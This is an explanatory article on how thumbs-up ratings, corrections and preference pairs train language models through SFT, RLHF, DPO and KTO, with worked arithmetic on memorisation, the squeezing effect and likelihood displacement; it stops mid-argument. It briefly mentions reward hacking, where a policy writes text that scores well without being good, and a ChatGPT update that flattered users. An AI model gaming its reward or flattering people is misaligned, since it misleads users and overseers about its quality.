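# How negative examples, corrections and user ratings shape language models, and how much is generalised or memorised

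## How human feedback enters training

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, which teaches it to continue documents. They then post-train it to answer questions. Human judgement enters mostly during post-training. People write example answers, choose between answers, correct poor ones, or press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons on replies in ordinary chats. Developers use some of these judgements to adjust the weights.

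The best known way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still being revised in September 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a larger suite of methods. Some of these methods use only the answer a person liked, while others also use the disliked answer as a negative example, which training makes less likely. Much of the research on the subject is about whether a model learns a general habit from such examples or only memorises them.

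### The routes of one thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a tenancy agreement in two sentences, gets six paragraphs back and presses thumbs-down. The system records the conversation, the answer and the negative rating. An engineer cannot tell from this record alone whether the user objected to the length, the tone or a wrong date.

The record may well never be used for training. Lambert thinks it likely that even among comparisons developers have paid for, millions of dollars' worth never reach a final model. He adds that data tends to become outdated if it doesn't fit straight into a training pipeline. A judgement helps most when it concerns an answer from the model being trained or a close relative of it (loosely called on-policy data). Old clicks may therefore be less helpful, because the developer may have already retired the model that wrote the answers.

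A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down may instead be added to a total. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty ChatGPT update, describes trials in which the company releases a model to a small number of users and looks at these totals among other measures. Ratings counted this way don't train the model, but they can affect which version is released to everyone.

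If the click does become training data, the developer can use it to help train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The developer can also use it to train the chatbot directly, with the six paragraphs as a negative example. Or the developer can pass the conversation to an annotator, who writes the two-sentence summary the user wanted. In that case, the click only identifies an answer that needs work. The developer can use one click in several of these ways. OpenAI mentions using thumbs data as a measure in trial releases and as an extra reward signal in the update at fault.

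### Imitating the rewritten answer

The annotator's summary suits the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers token by token. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the collection $D$ of such examples. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A forty-token summary contributes forty terms, and each shrinks as the model gives more probability to the token the annotator wrote.

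Pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference, Lambert explains, is that in fine-tuning developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. The formula has no term for a bad answer. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) call this a practical drawback in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, because fine-tuning generally offers only examples of desired behaviour, which makes it hard to give a negative signal. Once the annotator has supplied a replacement, the six paragraphs are not used in training.

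A developer can use both texts by making them into a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, with the rewritten summary marked as preferred and the six paragraphs as rejected. More often, a labeler picks the better of two answers written by a model, because judging answers takes less effort than writing a good one. The label records only which of the two the labeler preferred. Lambert notes that both answers in a pair may be correct, or both wrong, so a rejected answer can still be a decent one.

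### Turning pairs into a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To learn that number from pairs, developers usually borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. In it, the probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

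The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three points 95. Adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the reward model's weights $\phi$ that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

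where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $D$ now a collection of pairs. The reward model normally starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs one score in place of token probabilities.

A lone thumbs-down does not fit this loss as it stands, because there is no second response to compare it with, but reward models can also learn from single ratings. Pappu and colleagues describe one that gives positive scores to completions people rated good and negative scores to those they rated bad. In the code-suggestion tools they discuss, programmers often give these ratings without clicking a rating button. They accept a suggestion by pressing Tab and reject it by typing something else.

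The best documented early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI's customers supplied many of the prompts, with a cap of 200 per user. About forty contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, even though OpenAI had screened and instructed them, so a single verdict is fairly weak evidence of what the next person would say.

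### Reinforcement learning against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs a person for each judgement. The policy receives prompts and writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

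In the first term, $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy wrote the answer. The second term is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the policy is twenty times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, the penalty subtracts 0.3 points from that answer's reward.

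*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so a policy that strays far from them may produce text that scores well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Without the penalty, the policy might also produce only a handful of high-scoring replies.

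InstructGPT's three datasets held about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The last set had no human labels. The team could repeat the last two stages, and some of the answers that contractors ranked came from models already trained by reinforcement learning. Recipes have grown since, so a user's rating is now one of many more signals than in 2022. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. By 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train ten or so specialist models and then distil them into one. In most popular open preference datasets, a strong model, not a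 person, picks the better answer.

### Training the policy on the judgements themselves

Rafailov's team showed that the reward model is, mathematically, dispensable. The RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Solving for the reward, though, splits it into two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probabilities under $\pi^*$ and under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry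 formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term cancels. Let $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ stand for $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how far the policy in training has moved towards an answer. Putting the policy where the reward model used to stand then produces the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

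At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both values of $\rho_\theta$ are zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ (about 0.69). The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Several variants change the details of this method. One of them, identity preference optimization (IPO), softens the target so that the policy overfits less to noisy labels.

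DPO still needs pairs, and users rarely supply them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes, most practical feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response with nothing to set beside it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for exactly that case. With $\rho_\theta$ as in the DPO loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

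The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The baseline $z_0$ is the KL divergence between policy and reference, which the method estimates with little compute by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. As before, $\beta$ controls how quickly the effect levels off. For the tenancy summary, the loss shrinks as $\rho_\theta$ for the six paragraphs falls below the baseline. Because the sigmoid is flat at both ends, an answer already far below the baseline has almost no further effect on training.

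The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues weighted desirable and undesirable examples equally by default, and found that the method generally did best when the desirable examples carried between one and one and a half times the total weight of the undesirable ones. These results mostly contradict the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, which infers from the psychologists' finding that a thumbs-down should affect the model more than a thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that undesirable examples should carry more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding the worst outputs matters more.

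The same team tested whether unpaired judgements are enough. They used KTO to train Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, on only one answer per prompt, discarding 72 per cent of the data. Its answers beat the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are nearly four points either way, so I would not call this a win for KTO, but losing the pairing evidently did little harm. The labels came from a research dataset of ranked answers, and a click from an irritated user is likely to be noisier.

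### Where the rejected text ends up

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts RLHF, which uses preference data to train a reward model that is then used to train the policy, with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference data.

Under RLHF, the six paragraphs are used only to train the reward model. Pappu and colleagues point out that the reinforcement-learning stage uses only the prompts from its dataset and discards the answers that came with them. The policy may well learn to avoid long summaries, but its negative examples are long summaries that it has just written and that received low scores. The reward model produces those scores by extrapolating from people's earlier judgements of other texts. If the reward model has wrongly learned from the click that users dislike summaries of contracts, for example, the policy will learn this too.

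DPO and KTO include $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, or its unpaired equivalent, in the policy's own loss, so every token of the six paragraphs affects the weights of the model that people will use. This removes the risk that a separate reward model learns the wrong lesson from the click. But it also trains the policy directly on the words of a real conversation, which matters if the conversation was private. The current policy may also be very unlikely to write the rejected text, in which case training works to make an unlikely answer even less likely. Some developers reduce this second problem by sampling new pairs from the current model, as online versions of DPO do. This brings the method closer to RLHF, but a difference remains because the rejected text still enters the policy's loss.

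However, an RLHF pipeline normally begins with SFT. If the developer adds a good answer, such as the annotator's two-sentence summary, to the SFT set, the policy trains on those exact words whichever method follows.

### Three senses of "memorised" and "generalised"

Researchers have used "memorise" and "generalise" in at least three senses when studying how models learn from feedback, and each sense needs its own test.

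Verbatim memorisation means that a model reproduces a training text, exactly or nearly, when given its beginning. To test for it, Pappu and colleagues split a training example into a prompt and a target, give the model the prompt and compare its output with the target. They count a match if the number of edits needed to turn one into the other is at most a tenth of the longer text's length. They point out that a match doesn't always show memorisation. For example, any competent model given the code `range(10` will add the closing bracket, whether or not it has seen that line before.

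Counterfactual memorisation deals with the bracket problem. It measures how much better a model does on an example when that example was in its training data than when it was not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, define it for preference pairs as

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y_w \succ y_l)\;\big|\;\text{pair in the training data}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y_w \succ y_l)\;\big|\;\text{pair held out}\,\big],$$

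where $p(y_w\succ y_l)$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the person actually made, and the averages run over many separately trained copies. They trained 25 copies on random subsets of the data, so that each pair was present for 20 of them and absent for the other five. If the copies that saw a pair give the right choice 0.95 and the others give it 0.60, then CM is 0.35 and a large part of the success is memory. With 0.95 and 0.93 it is 0.02, and the pair taught the model next to nothing that the other pairs had not. A pair that every copy gets wrong, at 0.30 and 0.28, has the same CM of 0.02, which is why Verhoeven's team report the two averages separately as well.

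Feedback transfers when it changes a model's behaviour on prompts unlike those people gave feedback on. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96 per cent English and contained little code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, whereas the original GPT-3 needed careful prompting to do so. They tried examples rather than measuring this systematically, but the model is unlikely to have managed it by recalling stored answers.

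A model can generalise in one of these senses and memorise in another, and the reward models in Verhoeven and colleagues' study did both. In PRISM, one of the study's datasets, people compared answers from 21 different chatbots. The reward models learned the style of the chatbots that people tended to like and gave that style higher scores in pairs outside their training data, which is a crude form of generalisation. In some pairs, however, the person had rejected the answer from the chatbot that people usually preferred. The reward models handled these exceptions tolerably well when the pair had been in their training data and much worse when it had not, so the exceptions show high counterfactual memorisation. Verbatim memorisation does not arise, because a reward model outputs a number rather than text.

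Similar combinations are possible in the tenancy summary example. After training, a policy might write shorter summaries of every kind of document but be unable to reproduce the six paragraphs. Another might reproduce them word for word when given their opening line, but still write at the same length as before.

### Context, memory features and weights

Suppose the user types "two sentences, please" under the six paragraphs instead of pressing a button. The model usually replies with a short summary at once, although no training has taken place. For each reply, the chat application sends the model one long sequence of tokens, called the context: a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, then every earlier turn of the conversation, then the new message. The model computes its reply from this context, using the same weights as before. If the user opens a new chat, the context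 no longer contains the request, so a long summary is as likely as it was originally.

With a memory feature, this can last for months. The application saves a note, for example that the user prefers short summaries, and adds it to the context of later chats. To the user this looks just like learning, but the note affects only that user's chats, so someone else who asks the same question still gets a six-paragraph answer.

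Developers also use the context to change a model's behaviour. When ChatGPT had become too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the model's previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Both steps affected all users, so a change that everyone notices on the same day may not be a change in the weights. If the new behaviour persists in a fresh chat with memory off, that shows only that the cause lies outside the user's own history.

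A correction in a chat can still affect the weights later if the developer adds the conversation to a training set. What the model learns then depends on which answers count towards the loss. Lambert describes two common choices for conversations with several turns. In the first, only the last answer counts, and everything before it serves as context. In the tenancy chat, this trains the model to shorten a summary after a complaint but leaves its first reply much the same. In the second, every answer by the model counts, so it also learns to imitate the six paragraphs the user objected to, unless someone has removed them. To make the first reply shorter, the developer has to remove the complaint and pair the original request with the two-sentence summary.

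## What the mathematics says a negative example does

When a developer trains a policy directly on a rejected answer, as DPO would on the six paragraphs, the training lowers that answer's probability. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so other answers must gain what the rejected one loses. A thumbs-down doesn't show which answers should gain. The arithmetic of the model's last step determines where the probability goes, and the largest share usually goes to the answer the model was already most likely to give.

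### One step against one of four answers

For every token it could write next, a language model computes a number called a logit, $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model chooses among four complete answers in this way, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. One gradient step of size $\eta$ against answer $y$ moves the logits in the direction that lowers $\log p_y$ fastest:

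$$z_y \to z_y - \eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other answer } i.$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its answer's current probability. With $\eta = 1$, a step against the 0.05 answer lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the others by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. The table gives the probabilities after this step and after the same step against the 0.60 answer.

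| Answer | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by only 0.037 but raises A's by 0.108. The other 0.071 comes from B and C, which nobody had rejected. B and C lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The step against A lowers the probability of A, the favourite, and raises that of all three alternatives.

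For very small steps, there is a simple test of whether an answer $i$ other than $y$ gains. It does so only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y.$$

In this example, the squared probabilities sum to 0.435. The threshold for a step against D is therefore 0.385, and only A exceeds it. The threshold for a step against A is negative, so every other answer gains probability. The sum of squares is large when one answer dominates, which is common in trained models. If the rejected answer is also very unlikely, the most likely answer may be the only one that gains probability.

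The effect of a negative example therefore depends on how likely the model already is to give that answer. If the current model usually answers the tenancy question with six paragraphs, making that answer less likely raises the probability of alternatives, including shorter summaries. If the six paragraphs came from a retired model and the current one would hardly ever write them, the same training mostly raises the probability of the answer that is already most likely, which could be a five-paragraph summary.

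Unlikely answers cause less trouble in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained writes its own negative examples. It would write D only about once in twenty attempts, so D would rarely be used as a negative example. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which the change to another token's logit is proportional to the wrong token's probability multiplied by the other token's probability. The more likely alternatives still gain most. In the example, the step against A raises B from five times as likely as D to about six times. The paper argues that repeated negative feedback takes probability away from valid but less common lines of reasoning. That would take many steps, though, or errors other than the model's most likely answer, because the single step against A makes the probabilities more even.

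### The DPO gradient

DPO works on stored pairs, so nothing ensures that the policy would ever write the rejected answer. It does, however, raise the preferred answer in the same step. Rafailov and colleagues differentiated their loss to show how the two pushes combine:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w_\theta = \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_\theta(x,y_l)-\rho_\theta(x,y_w))\big).$$

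Training moves against this gradient, so the first term in the inner brackets raises the log probability of the preferred answer and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The weighting factor $w_\theta$ scales both changes. It starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model did. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.44 once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown tenfold, 0.20 once it has grown a millionfold, and 0.80 if it has fallen a millionfold. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the policy has shifted towards the rejected answer relative to the reference. Rafailov's team found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

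The factor depends on the gap between the two answers, not on how likely the rejected answer is now. A rejected answer with a probability of one in a million can get the same weight as one with a probability of 0.60. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper about models that process images as well as text, identifies such "easy negatives" as the cases where DPO's weighting often does too little to weaken the downward push.

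The loss also does not fix the absolute probabilities of the two answers. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The preferred answer goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, so the loss improves, even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call what happens in the step against D the "squeezing effect". They proved that, for a simple softmax classifier, a step against one output always lowers that output's probability and always raises the probability of whichever other output was most likely. They also describe a trend for the squeeze to be worse when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few outputs and when the rejected output is already unlikely.

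They illustrated this with a classifier that had 50 possible outputs and gave most of the probability to numbers 5 to 11. A training step against number 11, the most probable, moved probability to 6, 9 and 10. A step against number 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, greatly increased the probability of number 11 and lowered that of almost every other output, including 6, 9 and 10. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reproduced the result in *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

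Ren and Sutherland tested whether language models behave the same way by fine-tuning several small ones, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to unrelated questions and strings of random words. None of these probabilities rose over the course of DPO. Probability shifted instead to the tokens that were already most likely at each position. Their combined log probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during SFT. A string of the most likely tokens is not necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

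Rewordings of rejected answers lost probability faster than rewordings of preferred ones, although the models had trained on neither set of rewordings. The negative examples therefore affected texts with similar content as well as the exact words, at least for the same prompt.

More SFT before DPO made the decline steeper. SFT concentrates probability on the preferred answers and eventually makes the rejected ones less likely, so DPO then pushes down answers that are already improbable. Ren and Sutherland therefore proposed including the rejected answers in the SFT data, so that they are fairly likely when DPO starts pushing them down. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more comparisons than it won against one trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3 Haiku. For the tenancy summary, this would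 mean training the policy to write the six paragraphs before training it not to, and the gain doesn't seem worth the privacy risk if the conversation was private.

### When the preferred answer loses

The squeezing proof covers only the downward push on the rejected answer. When training also pushes the preferred answer up, the terms that favour the most likely answer cancel, provided both answers are single tokens after the same prompt and each logit can move independently. With B preferred and D rejected in the four-answer example, a combined step raises B's logit by one, lowers D's by one and leaves the other two unchanged. B's probability then rises from 0.25 to about 0.49. By this reasoning, the preferred answer should always gain probability in a case this simple.

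Training a model to prefer one answer to another often fails to make the preferred answer more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers lose probability while the preference loss improves. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with in a single token, and ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained.

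Some of the displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to a response with the opposite meaning. The preferred token also lost probability when they skipped the initial SFT or used IPO instead of DPO.

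The logits in a real model cannot move independently. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token has its own list, the unembedding $W_i$, and its logit is the inner product $W_i \cdot h$. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a nonzero inner product with that direction.

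An invented model with only one dimension, a scale of negativity, shows how training a preference for "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" the most likely answer. "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and their starting probabilities are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by $1 - 2 = -1$, away from negativity. If everything else in the logits stays fixed, the logit for "Yes" rises by 1, while those for "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.32 and 0.02. As intended, "No" is now 19 times as likely as "Never", up from seven times, but the model mostly answers "Yes". Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but Razin's team found that the difference between those of two similar tokens often points largely away from what they have in common.

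The same reasoning works for whole answers. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers with respect to the weights. After one small step on a single pair,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\, w_\theta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The preferred answer loses probability when the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, because pushing the rejected answer down then lowers the preferred answer's probability more than pushing the preferred answer up raises it. If the two answers are identical, the pushes cancel and nothing changes. Nearly identical answers are riskier, because most of what they share cancels and training acts on the small remainder.

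Such pairs are common in preference data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one only adds that he is the protagonist. The overlap was positive in 71 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs measured on a Llama model.

To find the pairs that do most harm, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

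$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along each answer. They computed it for every pair in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted almost nothing. Long rejected answers tend to raise the score, because they add more positive terms to $H_w\cdot H_l$, so two sentences preferred to six paragraphs may well be a risky pair.

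Squeezing and likelihood displacement overlap, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same effect, but the single-token experiments suggest that they are not quite the same. In those experiments, the push that causes squeezing cancels, yet the preferred token still loses probability. Both effects can occur in longer answers, because once two answers differ by a token, their later tokens follow different texts and the pushes at those positions no longer cancel exactly.

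### How training to refuse produced fewer refusals

Razin's team then tried DPO on a task where displacement could do harm. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each request in an unsafe set. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both answers were of the same kind, a reward model ranked them.

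More than 70 per cent of the prompts produced two refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the result. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

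The models had written these answers themselves shortly before training, so the rejected refusals were answers they would give. Such on-policy data avoids the worst of the squeezing effect, but it can produce more pairs of near-identical answers, which cause another problem. Here, a rejected refusal was a poor negative example because the preferred answer was also a refusal.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusals above their starting level. Adding an SFT term directly rewarding the preferred answer also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering worked when up to 15 per cent of the pairs were kept, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

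Displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. In mathematics few answers are right, so probability taken from a correct solution is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

### Remedies that weaken the push

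Filtering leaves the loss as it is. Yang and colleagues changed it by multiplying the rejected answer's term by a number $f$ slightly below one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

They showed that when the two gradients overlap, lowering $f$ protects the preferred answer but generally reduces the gap between it and the rejected one. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored out of ten by another model, Llama 3-8B got 6.51 with ordinary DPO ($f = 1$), 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. The improvement at $f = 0.9$ is small. With $f = 1.05$, which strengthens the negative push by 5%, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

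Mouiche and Bahi compared this and other remedies on Pythia-410M, a small open model. Cal-DPO and IPO both aim for a fixed target, so the gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not keep growing. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected answer only once that answer has become unlikely. The numbers are changes in log probability since SFT.

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Gap between preferred and rejected |
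|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | +8.86 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | +14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes the exact preferred text about 150,000 times less likely. Including the rejected answers in SFT did not reduce the fall for preferred answers here, which counts against Ren and Sutherland's remedy, though it somewhat reduced the fall for unrelated answers. The need for a remedy depends heavily on the model. Ordinary DPO on the same data changed the log-probability of the preferred answers by only −0.06 in LLaMA-7B but by −6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, a model of the same size.

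Gate-DPO improved the probabilities, but there is only modest evidence that it improved the answers. AI judges preferred its answers in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, which used only 30 prompts. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which beat ordinary DPO after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Keeping the preferred answer's probability from falling may therefore matter less for overall quality than the size of the fall suggests, even if it matters a great deal in cases like the refusals.

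### Is the fall inevitable?

DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, whose KL penalty should keep the policy close to the reference model on every possible answer. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved that the same DPO loss also follows from a much weaker objective, which penalises movement only on answers in the dataset, typically two per prompt. The loss alone therefore cannot determine which objective the training optimises. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as both of those in it, which is very likely, the best policy under the weaker objective reduces both to at most $1/e$, or 37 per cent, of their original probability.

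SquaredPO, the paper's alternative, in effect replaces the fixed $\beta$ with one that grows as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which works against a further fall. In the paper's experiments, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a stronger claim from earlier work, that DPO inevitably makes the preferred answer less likely. The argument rests on an identity for answers drawn from the reference model:

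$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0.$$

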